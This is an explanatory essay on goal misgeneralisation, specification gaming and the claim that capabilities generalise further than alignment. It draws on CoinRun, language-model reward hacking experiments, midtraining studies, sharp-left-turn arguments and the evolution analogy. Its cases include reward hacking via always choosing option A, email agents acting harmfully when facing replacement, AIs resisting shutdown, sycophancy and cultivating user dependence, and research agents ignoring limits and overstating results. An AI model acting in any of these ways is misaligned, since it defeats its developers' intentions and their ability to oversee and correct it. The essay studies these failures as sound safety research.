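All three systems fail the specification standard, but they differ on the pattern standard. In CoinRun, the training levels fit "go right" and "get the coin" equally well. Monster Gridworld gave some evidence for the intended goal, because the agent got points for eating apples and never for a shield. Gopher had the strongest evidence, since its prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Anyone who counts that instruction as part of the data can reasonably say that Gopher missed the best-supported rule.

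### If the designers had wanted the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, describes the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That description fits every level in the original game, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do if someone puts the coin in the middle of a level.

Suppose the designers had wanted an agent that reaches the end of each level, and had put the coin there because a program can easily detect when an agent touches it. Then the agent that runs past a misplaced coin does what they wanted. An agent that goes for the coin would disappoint them, because touching the coin ends the level, so the agent would stop halfway and still collect full reward.

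| | Agent runs to the end | Agent goes for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the coin is elsewhere | low | high |
| Designers wanted the coin | goal misgeneralisation | works as intended |
| Designers wanted the end of the level | works as intended | specification gaming |

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well by the stated reward in a way the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the system scores badly by that reward in the new setting. Shah and colleagues explain the difference using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring rule they build, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives leads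 to goal misgeneralisation.

The runner in the lower left-hand entry is also a problem for Langosco and colleagues' formal definition. Its reward is low and its behaviour is purposeful, so it meets the definition of goal misgeneralisation even though its designers are satisfied. The definition matches what people expect only when the reward and the designers' intention agree in the new setting as well as in training.

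With real systems, it can be hard to find out which failure occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they might have preferred the advice to a refusal, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

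### How many telling examples does training need?

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to fix in some environments than in others. Moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a large effect, which has encouraged the view that the problem is easy to fix. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left-hand corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" serves as a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal in one environment when only about 1% of levels were distinguishing, but in the other two it went on pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% were.

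Distinguishing levels may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, and gets no reward in the distinguishing levels, loses at most α in average reward. If α is 0.01 and training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, training could end with this policy.

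The paper's remedy is to train the agent on levels that an adversary chooses to maximise the agent's *regret*, which is the difference between the reward the best policy would get in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has very high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward under any distribution of levels from the same environment.

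In practice the method usually did better than ordinary training. All the regret-based versions worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. But in the environment with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward poorly.

The adversary has the advantage of not needing to know in advance which proxy the agent will learn. But it does need a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, and the paper acknowledges that rewards often go wrong in such unusual cases. If the company with the expense model used this method and based the reward for large claims on the auditor's old habits, the adversary would find the duplicates and train the model to approve them. The method therefore helps an agent meet the specification standard, but it helps with the intention standard only where the reward is already right.

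### The same failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model version of CoinRun. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A, so every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

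Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy was 82% after training on shuffled options and 31% after training with the answer always at A, where guessing would give 25%. After the second kind of training, it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then selected A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 19% of test questions according to a mechanical check of the numbers, and on 66% according to another language model that judged the reasoning. Even the lower estimate shows a capability that isn't visible in the final answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B used it and is larger than Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly didn't.

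Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered, while others kept preferring A. Two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions, although that test had only 50 questions. The paper's title refers to reward hacking, but the behaviour fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation better, because a model that always chooses A scores badly once the answers are shuffled.

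A more artificial demonstration comes from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model to answer in either of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The model at this stage behaved like a mixture,

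π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x),

where x is the question, y the reply, π₁ and π₂ are the two characters, and the weights w₁ and w₂ were each about one half. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the questions labelled A only. Alice earns more reward there, so training raised w₁ almost to 1. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses them.

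The model could still answer, since the questions were the same. Training had changed how often each character appears, but not what either one does. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose characters depended on the year in the question. Training it on tasks from 2025 left it underperforming on tasks from 2026, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with those from 2027. The researchers planted these characters deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. Still, their result shows that success in training can make a model worse elsewhere.

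Developers have also tried to influence which of several goals a language model learns from ambiguous examples. The cheese-preference experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used *midtraining*, an extra stage in which the model learns from documents about its intended values before it trains on examples of good behaviour. In a more realistic test, two models each acted as a company's email agent and discovered that the company might replace them. Midtraining followed by training on examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after models were trained in reasoning.

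In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples late in training favour the wrong goal. Their models assigned crews to fictional trading voyages, either by following a charter or by maximising profit. One model first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

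In CoinRun, 2% of the training levels did much to correct the agent's goal, whereas 2% of the examples here were enough to make it wrong. Both results probably have the same explanation. When nearly all the data fit two goals, the few examples that fit only one can have a very large influence on which goal the agent learns, whether or not it is the intended one. The expense company's data are similar, since only the 40 approved duplicates distinguish the auditor's rule from the written policy.

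The profit-seeking model may not have generalised badly. Profit explains all 8,192 of its examples, while the charter explains 98%. By the pattern standard, the model followed the better-supported rule, unless the earlier documents also count as evidence. It fails the intention standard because some of its examples were wrong. Those wrong examples also mean that it is not a clean case of goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it.

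Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but that no later example demonstrated. When the later examples correctly demonstrated the charter's other rules, midtraining raised obedience to these two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain is real, but a dispatcher that follows a rule about half the time is still too unreliable to depend on.

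### Soares's two failures, and the dispute over the word

Nate Soares objects that people use "goal misgeneralisation" for two different problems. He imagines AIs that behave in training as if they were trying to make people happy. One AI has a subtly wrong concept of happiness, which matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones that only a powerful AI could bring about, such as people kept permanently on opioids. Another AI never aimed to make people happy. Its various other goals happened to balance out into behaviour its trainers liked, and a new setting upset the balance. Soares adds that one AI could have both problems, and that AIs can go wrong in other ways too.

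The two problems need different solutions. For the AI with the wrong concept, developers would have to make its idea of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. For the AI with the mixture, they would first have to get it to pursue a single concept. Soares worries that people who confuse the two problems assume a cleverer AI will understand what "happy" means and that this will solve the problem, although an AI can understand a goal without having it.

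The Monster Gridworld agent is rather like the AI with the mixture. The weight it gave to shields and apples produced good play while there were monsters, but not once they were gone. The agent that had learned to find a yellow line, and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, is closer to the AI with the wrong concept. It still looked for its target, but identified it by colour rather than shape. These comparisons are loose, because the experiments do not show what concepts, if any, the networks had.

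A researcher who helped write the definition in Langosco et al. disagreed with Soares about the first AI, arguing that an agent rewarded for making people happy does well by the training objective even if it makes them happy in a horrible way. The researcher would call that a misspecified reward and keep "goal misgeneralisation" for the AI with the mixture. This reply depends on what the reward function would return for people on opioids, a case that never came up in training. The researcher admitted that it is doubtful to extend a reward function beyond its training distribution at all, which is a serious admission because every definition above judges new behaviour by the old reward. The researcher thought the definition had other flaws too, but knew of no alternative with smaller flaws.

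Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" is a misleading word for both problems, and even more misleading for the mixture. An AI that never had the concept of happiness cannot have extended that concept wrongly. His own example is human evolution, though that comparison is disputed.

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* makes a related complaint through two characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. When Simplicia mentions misgeneralisation, Doomimir answers that the goals people wanted are not a property of the training data. "The danger comes from correct generalization implying something you don't want," he says. Simplicia suggests the term "mal-generalization" instead, and he accepts it.

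Doomimir is applying the pattern standard, and he is right that the designers' wishes are not in the data. But he goes too far in calling the result "correct generalization". In CoinRun the training levels fit both "go right" and "get the coin", so they don't settle whether running right is correct or mistaken. To call it correct, he would need a measure by which it is the better-supported rule. Langosco and colleagues say that running right appears to be easier for the agent to learn, but that measure is circular if "easier" only means that their agent learned it.

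When a programmer says her software did the wrong thing, she means that it didn't do what she planned, and nobody takes her to mean that the computer misread its instructions. People could understand "misgeneralise" in the same way, which is a sensible defence of the word. One critic of the word granted this, but thought it still invites confusion by hinting that there is a natural correct continuation. The critic proposed "malgeneralisation" for an outcome that someone simply didn't want, but then worried that people would hear "malicious" in it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already used a similar word in 2018. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, he contrasted *benign* failures, where an agent is no longer capable, with *malign* ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective.

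The programmer's defence works well when the designers' plan covers the new case. Designers who wanted the agent to get the coin can say that it went wrong, and everyone will understand them. The defence works less well when the plan does not cover the new case, for example because the designer only ever thought about coins at the ends of levels. Using a different word would not help there, since even "malgeneralisation" requires a view about what the agent should have done.

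### Could anyone have predicted it?

Davis's characters also argue about a matter of fact. Simplicia finds the CoinRun result unsurprising, because going right and going to the coin were equivalent in training, and placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of levels corrects the behaviour. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that particular failure, and says that people will have to make such predictions for very powerful systems.

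The experiments give him some support. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents favoured shape over colour. Earlier work had found that image-processing networks favour shape too, so a well-informed researcher might have wrongly predicted that the first agent would follow shape.

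Brown and Young nevertheless think that this kind of behaviour is predictable. They trained 108 agents, some on one target and others on two targets in succession, and gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments. Nothing in training had rewarded any particular choice there, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To test this, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

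1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

These preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents that learned to value a feature of their first target often kept valuing it after training on a second target that lacked it. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features. Brown and Young then built a simple model of this process, in which simulated training adjusts a few variables that represent what the agent values. The model predicted the agents' preferences well, even for types of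 training sequence it had not been fitted to.

They try to predict what an agent will pursue after a given course of training, and they can do this without deciding which goal would have been correct. A developer could still compare the prediction with what the company wants and change the training before anyone uses the system. So far the method has worked on mazes with a few colours and shapes. Doomimir's challenge concerns much larger systems, for which nobody has a comparable list of features a model might come to value.

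## In what sense do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

The CoinRun agent kept its skill at avoiding lava and monsters in levels where it no longer did what its designers wanted. Some pessimists expect much more powerful AIs to fail in the same way by default, and say that capabilities generalise further than alignment. The best-known statement of this claim is in *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based his prediction of a *sharp left turn* on the same claim. In a sharp left turn, an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

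People who make this claim judge capabilities by the reality standard and alignment by the intention standard. Pessimists argue that training and the world push an AI towards true beliefs and working plans much more reliably than towards what its designers intended.

### Many tasks, the same lessons

The argument starts from the fact that a powerful AI will have to act in situations its training did not include. Developers can't let an AI try dangerous things, see which ones kill people and penalise those. They also can't pay for a million failed attempts at a project like building nanotechnology. If an AI ever does such things, both its skills and its good behaviour will have to carry over from safer, cheaper training. Yudkowsky adds that becoming more intelligent is itself a large distribution shift, because it gives the AI options it did not have before. The Monster Gridworld agent went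 through a tiny version of this shift when it destroyed all the monsters and entered a situation its training had rarely included.

Pessimists expect skills to carry over because very different tasks teach the same lessons. Writing software and designing a drug both require an AI to weigh evidence, notice its mistakes and plan ahead. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, where a few simple laws hold for everything that people count. Training also corrects mistakes about the world fairly consistently. When an AI believes something false, it makes wrong predictions, the loss rises, and the training algorithm changes the parameters responsible. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Soares calls good capabilities an "attractor well", meaning that training leads to them from many different starting points.

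Nothing similar determines what the AI will use these skills for, since an accurate map is as useful to a burglar as to a tourist. In Soares's terms, the goal that the AI pursues is a free parameter of the attractor well.

An example shows how training can leave such a parameter undetermined. Suppose an AI companion chooses whichever option has the highest value of K + wD, where K is how much the option helps the user, D is how dependent it makes the user on the AI, and w is a weight that training has to set. The designers want w to be zero. During training, the AI can choose only from the first three options in the table.

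| Option | Help, K | Dependence, D | Value, K + wD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Flattery | 6 | 1 | 6 + w |
| A curt reply | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Turning the user against their friends | 1 | 10 | 1 + 10w |

If w is anywhere between 0 and 2, the AI gives frank advice, which is what the designers want. Feedback on these choices is therefore the same for a weight of 0 as for a weight of 1. Later the AI becomes skilled enough to turn users against their friends, and it will do so if 1 + 10w is greater than 8, or w is above 0.7. An AI with a weight between 0.7 and 2 therefore behaves as the designers want in training and turns users against their friends afterwards. It need not have any false beliefs, and it needs a good understanding of people to find this fourth option.

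The weight w plays the same part here as c did in the continuation of 2, 4, 6. The example shows that a bad weight is possible but not that it is likely, because an inductive bias towards small weights would bring w close to zero. Pessimists need another reason to expect bad goals, and one they give is that human feedback can favour such goals. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. This is why rule A matched the training labels better than the company's written policy did in the expenses example.

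### Why restraints might not last

Developers could accept that an AI's goals will be imperfect and train it to let people correct it or shut it down. Researchers call this property *corrigibility*. But an AI can achieve very little after someone switches it off, or in Yudkowsky's words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI that plans well will notice this whatever its goal is. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

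Yudkowsky compares corrigibility to a special exception in arithmetic. In his example, a system trains on sums until it understands addition, and then learns that 222 + 222 = 555. It might repeat the exception on problems like those in its training. But everything else it knows about addition gives 444, so he expects the exception to fail on very different problems.

The comparison makes the conflict look more severe than it has to be. An exception for 222 + 222 contradicts arithmetic, whereas an AI that accepts shutdown isn't wrong about any fact. Accepting shutdown conflicts only with the AI's other goals, and how seriously depends on how strongly it holds them. Still, nearly all useful AIs will have some other goal, so the pressure Yudkowsky describes is real.

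Soares uses an imaginary company, OpenMind, to explain why good behaviour before the sharp left turn does not reassure him. OpenMind trains its AIs in many games and simulations, where they pursue objectives that staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game. They learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, which is supposed to teach them to limit their effects on the world, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but then one AI's capabilities start to extend far beyond its training.

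OpenMind had also trained this AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. That lesson carries over because avoiding this error is useful for almost any goal. So is avoiding shutdown, which is why the lesson about accepting shutdown does not carry over. Before the turn, the AI could not reason well enough for its goals and restraints to conflict, so the tests could not show which it would act on.

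Soares also gives little weight to the finding that language models answer moral questions well. Knowing what people consider right is knowledge about the world, so the reality standard applies to it, and an AI can have this knowledge without acting on it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) similarly distinguishes behaving well from behaving well for the right reasons. Developers can check a model's behaviour in some situations, but to be confident about the ones they can't check, they need it to behave well for the right reasons.

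A natural objection is that no evidence could count against this theory. Soares answers that he is saying in advance which evidence would not change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might change it, and so might AIs that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet specify the thresholds. He concedes that current sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared.

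Even on Soares's view, OpenMind's results should still be some evidence against his theory. Suppose its managers give the theory a 50% chance of being right. They think good test results were certain if he is wrong and 90% likely if he is right, since some AIs might have resisted shutdown early. After seeing good results, they should lower the 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. The tests provide much stronger evidence if a badly motivated AI would probably have failed them, so it matters a lot whether developers can design such tests.

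### Why capability is easier to hit

Pessimists have added several arguments since 2022. One is that the principles of good reasoning take less information to describe than human values do, so a learning method that favours simplicity will find those principles first. Optimists dispute how much of the description of human values an AI needs, because it can learn about those values from the same data as everything else. Another argument is that data about the world is cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, and that companies may at first earn more by making their AIs cleverer. Some pessimists also cite the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, though only as weak support, because the experiments show that skills can carry over to new situations when good behaviour does not, but not how often this will happen in powerful systems.

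Another argument is that general capability lowers almost any loss, so developers can produce a capable model even when they misunderstand their own training environment. Suppose they want a model to memorise weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be poor at recalling the weather, but it will have learned Spanish and many facts. Now suppose they mean to reward sincerity, but their raters actually reward agreeableness. The model will learn to be agreeable, and this mistake has no similar benefit for its alignment.

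An AI with the intended motives might score worse in training than one with other motives. An AI with something like human empathy, solving ten million calculus problems in a row, might spend some effort wondering whether this was a good use of its time. A more single-minded AI would score slightly better, and training would favour it. If this happens, the failure begins before any distribution shift, because the AI the developers want does not have the lowest loss on the training data. Nobody has measured how large such effects are, and an inductive bias or a well-chosen reward could outweigh a small effect.

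### Which mistakes would an AI correct by itself?

In the most distinctive of the newer arguments, pessimists argue that after training, a capable agent will find and repair flaws in its abilities but will not repair flaws in its values in the same way.

Their example of a flawed ability is a model that has learned to calculate logarithms properly except for one bad habit. Nearly all the logarithms in its training began with the digit 2, so it tends to start every answer with a 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, it answers 2.699. The model could catch the mistake by checking that 10 to the power 2.699 is about 500, not 5,000. If it skips the check and uses the number to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation will give strange results. A reasonably clever model can trace the problem back to the logarithm and ignore its habit next time. It doesn't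 need a teacher to correct it, because the error gets in the way of what it is trying to do.

The matching example for values is a model whose raters sometimes preferred flattery. The developers wanted it to value being nice to people, but it learned to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. If the model later notices the second desire in its own behaviour, it can judge that desire only by the values it already has. It might decide to get rid of its sycophancy, but it could just as well get rid of its niceness or combine the two into a new trait, and no test like the bridge simulation would fail if it chose badly.

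| | Flawed logarithms | Flawed values |
|---|---|---|
| What training taught | A correct method plus a habit of starting with 2 | Seeming nice plus making people dependent |
| What reveals a problem | Other calculations, programs that fail | Only the model's other values |
| Where correction leads | The true logarithm | Whatever the model's present values favour |

One reply is that a model could want to have the values its developers intended. It would then treat its sycophancy as an error and try to remove it. Pessimists accept this, but point out that developers would first have to give the model that desire and make it strong enough to override the others. This is a fair answer, but instilling one desire correctly is a smaller task than instilling every human value correctly, and that desire could help to correct the rest.

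The argument also partly favours the developers: if a model judges changes to its values by the values it already has, a model that starts with good values has reason to keep them. The asymmetry therefore leaves open whether a model's values will be good or bad at the end of training. But it implies that experience of the world will not bring them closer to what the developers intended afterwards, so any mistake that remains when the feedback stops is likely to persist.

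### Two readings of "further"

One participant in a forum discussion noticed that the pessimists' claim can mean two things. It could mean that skills work in a wider range of situations than virtues such as honesty and kindness do, or that ordinary training gives an AI general skills but not the motives its developers intended. The participant thought the arguments did not establish the first claim, and the pessimist in the discussion agreed that he meant the second.

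The difference matters because there is no obvious limit to the subjects an AI can be honest about. An AI that aims to tell people what it believes can do so about proteins as well as expense claims, even if it was trained only on expense claims. An AI that learned to say whatever its raters would accept may look just as honest in training. But it was never honest, so when it later misleads people about proteins, where the raters can't catch it, its honesty has not failed to generalise. Both AIs meet the persistence standard, but only the first meets the intention standard in both settings.

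Most of the pessimists' arguments support the second reading. The free parameter, the raters' errors and the breadth of capability as a target are all reasons training might never produce the intended motives. The argument about self-correction also supports this reading, because it starts from a flaw left by training and gives a reason why the flaw would remain. On this reading, "further" is slightly misleading, since it suggests that alignment carries over for some distance and then stops.

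The argument about restraints does give some support to the first reading. The AI in Soares's story really did accept shutdown in training, but it stopped doing so when it became able to plan around that disposition. Such an AI also fails the persistence standard. But the argument covers only dispositions that get in the way of an AI's goals, such as accepting shutdown or limiting its effects on the world. If an AI is planning for people's welfare, better planning gives it no similar reason to stop caring about them.

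Developers need different precautions under each of these readings. If training never produced the intended motives, they need to find that out before they rely on the AI, for example by examining the network's internal representations. If a good disposition might break down later, they need to keep checking it as the AI becomes more capable, even if their initial assessment was correct.

### Where a computer checks the answer

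In 2022 the claim about capabilities was mostly a prediction, but by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about it. Some of the strongest comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics, *proof assistants* are programs that can check every step of a formal proof. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) how an AI can use a proof assistant such as Lean to improve without new data from people. The AI searches for plausible proofs, Lean rejects the wrong ones, and the AI learns from those that pass. Byrnes gives Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example.

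Parts of AI research can also be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks, including optimising small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

An agent that does better than the experts can't simply be imitating them. These results are some evidence that skills can extend beyond what people have demonstrated, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected. But in each case a computer could score every attempt by a fixed measure. A proof assistant likewise applies the same rules to a school exercise and to a problem that has been open for decades.

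A checker also makes a system much more reliable than any single attempt. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.99%, and the checker will pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, somebody who takes one attempt at random has a 99.9% chance of getting a wrong one. So a system can solve extraordinary problems where a computer can check its answers and still be unreliable on problems of similar difficulty where nothing can.

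### Where nothing checks it quickly

Byrnes points out that moral philosophy, military strategy, law and running a business have no equivalent of Lean. Mathematicians also made progress for centuries without a proof checker. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. Byrnes sees some truth in the objection that people make little progress in fields without a checker, but he thinks it goes too far, because people need discernment even to decide which experiments are worth doing.

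Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agents had written, as if for a leading conference.

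The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then ruled out their hypotheses using small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent.

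These failures are some evidence against the idea that capable agents correct their own mistakes. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They knew that something was wrong and still failed to fix it, whereas the logarithm example makes self-correction look almost automatic.

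The agents also ignored explicit instructions, including strict limits on the length of the paper. This is hard to classify as a failure of capability or of alignment, because an agent might lose track of a rule during six days of work, or might remember it and give it too little weight. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer would depend on whether a little tuning made the agents keep to the limits.

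The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for the main experiment and found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are older than the best systems of late 2026. The experiment also can't show that the gap is growing, since it measured performance at only one time. Kapoor co-wrote both the study and the essay that draws on it.

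METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides further evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and in its earlier results the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

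So capability does not yet extend as far to tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. Open-ended projects also tend to be long and to require many different skills, which may explain part of the gap. But the pattern fits how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and developers can easily reward a correct proof or a working program. A good choice of research topic is harder to reward because its value may take years to become clear.

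The pessimists' argument has to be more precise to account for this. A bad research plan does have bad results, but they often come too late and are too vague for training to use. Some skills also have no outcome to measure them by. METR judged the evaluations by whether its own staff found them useful, which is closer to the intention standard than to the reality standard. Developers can improve capabilities of this kind only through human judgement or through whatever carries over from tasks with better feedback, so these capabilities share some of alignment's difficulty.

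Poor judgement still differs from unwanted values. An AI that wants to do good research has a reason to improve its judgement, and failed experiments will eventually give it some evidence about where it went wrong. Byrnes expects future AIs to acquire discernment in every field, as people did. An AI that wants people to depend on it could acquire the same discernment and become better at making them dependent.

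## Did humans keep to the goal that evolution selected for?

Pessimists often cite human evolution as a case where a blind search has already produced a general intelligence. Natural selection shaped people for reproductive success over many thousands of generations, but people then invented contraception. Pessimists conclude that an AI may end up with goals quite different from the one its training rewarded. Optimists dispute nearly every part of this comparison, including whether humans diverged at all.

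### Fitness and the analogy

In the simplest definition, an organism's *fitness* is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) gives the example of moths that have 300 offspring each, of which 1% survive to breed, so their fitness is 3. If a gene for darker wings raises survival to 1.33%, its carriers' fitness is 4. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the dark moths make up 4⁷/(3⁷ + 4⁷), or about 88%, of the population after seven generations.

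A gene can also spread by making its carriers help relatives, who may carry copies of it. *Inclusive genetic fitness* counts both routes. Suppose a woman gives up having one child so that her sister can raise three more. Her own child would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting a given rare gene from her, while each of her sister's children has a 1/4 chance of carrying it. The expected gain of 3/4 of a copy exceeds the loss of 1/2, so a gene that encourages such help will spread.

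In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm, fitness to the reward, and the world of early hunter-gatherers to the training distribution. Our ancestors could not yet reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Soares points out that when humans became able to reason about it, they kept their old motives instead of eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. He and Yudkowsky expect the same of a powerful AI. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026), the comparison is still their main argument on this point.

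### Did humans fail?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares argues that people do not pursue fitness as such. He imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, while keeping the person just as attractive to mates. Anyone who really pursued fitness would accept, but Soares would not. He also asks whether parents would stop loving children who moved into silicon and left their genomes behind. People can therefore love their children without caring about fitness.

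The question about silicon is less decisive if, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, fitness concerns the spread of traits and not of DNA molecules. Organisms could easily pack extra copies of their genome into every cell, but they generally don't. A silicon child with its parents' traits might then count as a partial success. One commenter on Sotala's essay proposed a test that avoids this problem. Sperm donors can have hundreds of biological children with almost no effort, yet very few men donate. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks while human drives were evolving, so selection could not have favoured using them. His reply explains why few men donate, but it also implies that human drives do not lead people to use new ways of increasing their fitness.

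In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores the score. If the score is the number of copies of human genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to destroy the motive to reproduce, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out for this reason, but nobody has found any.

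Critics answered that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's total size. Suppose carriers of some gene always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's fertility falls as the gene spreads, halving by the time everyone carries it. The gene still takes over, and the population ends up with 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as many offspring per head as before. Cannell replied that the exact definition does not matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable definition. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution produced a total failure. But humans score well largely because of their skill at farming and medicine, so the score does not measure how much they care about reproducing. In most countries, women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each that would keep the population stable.

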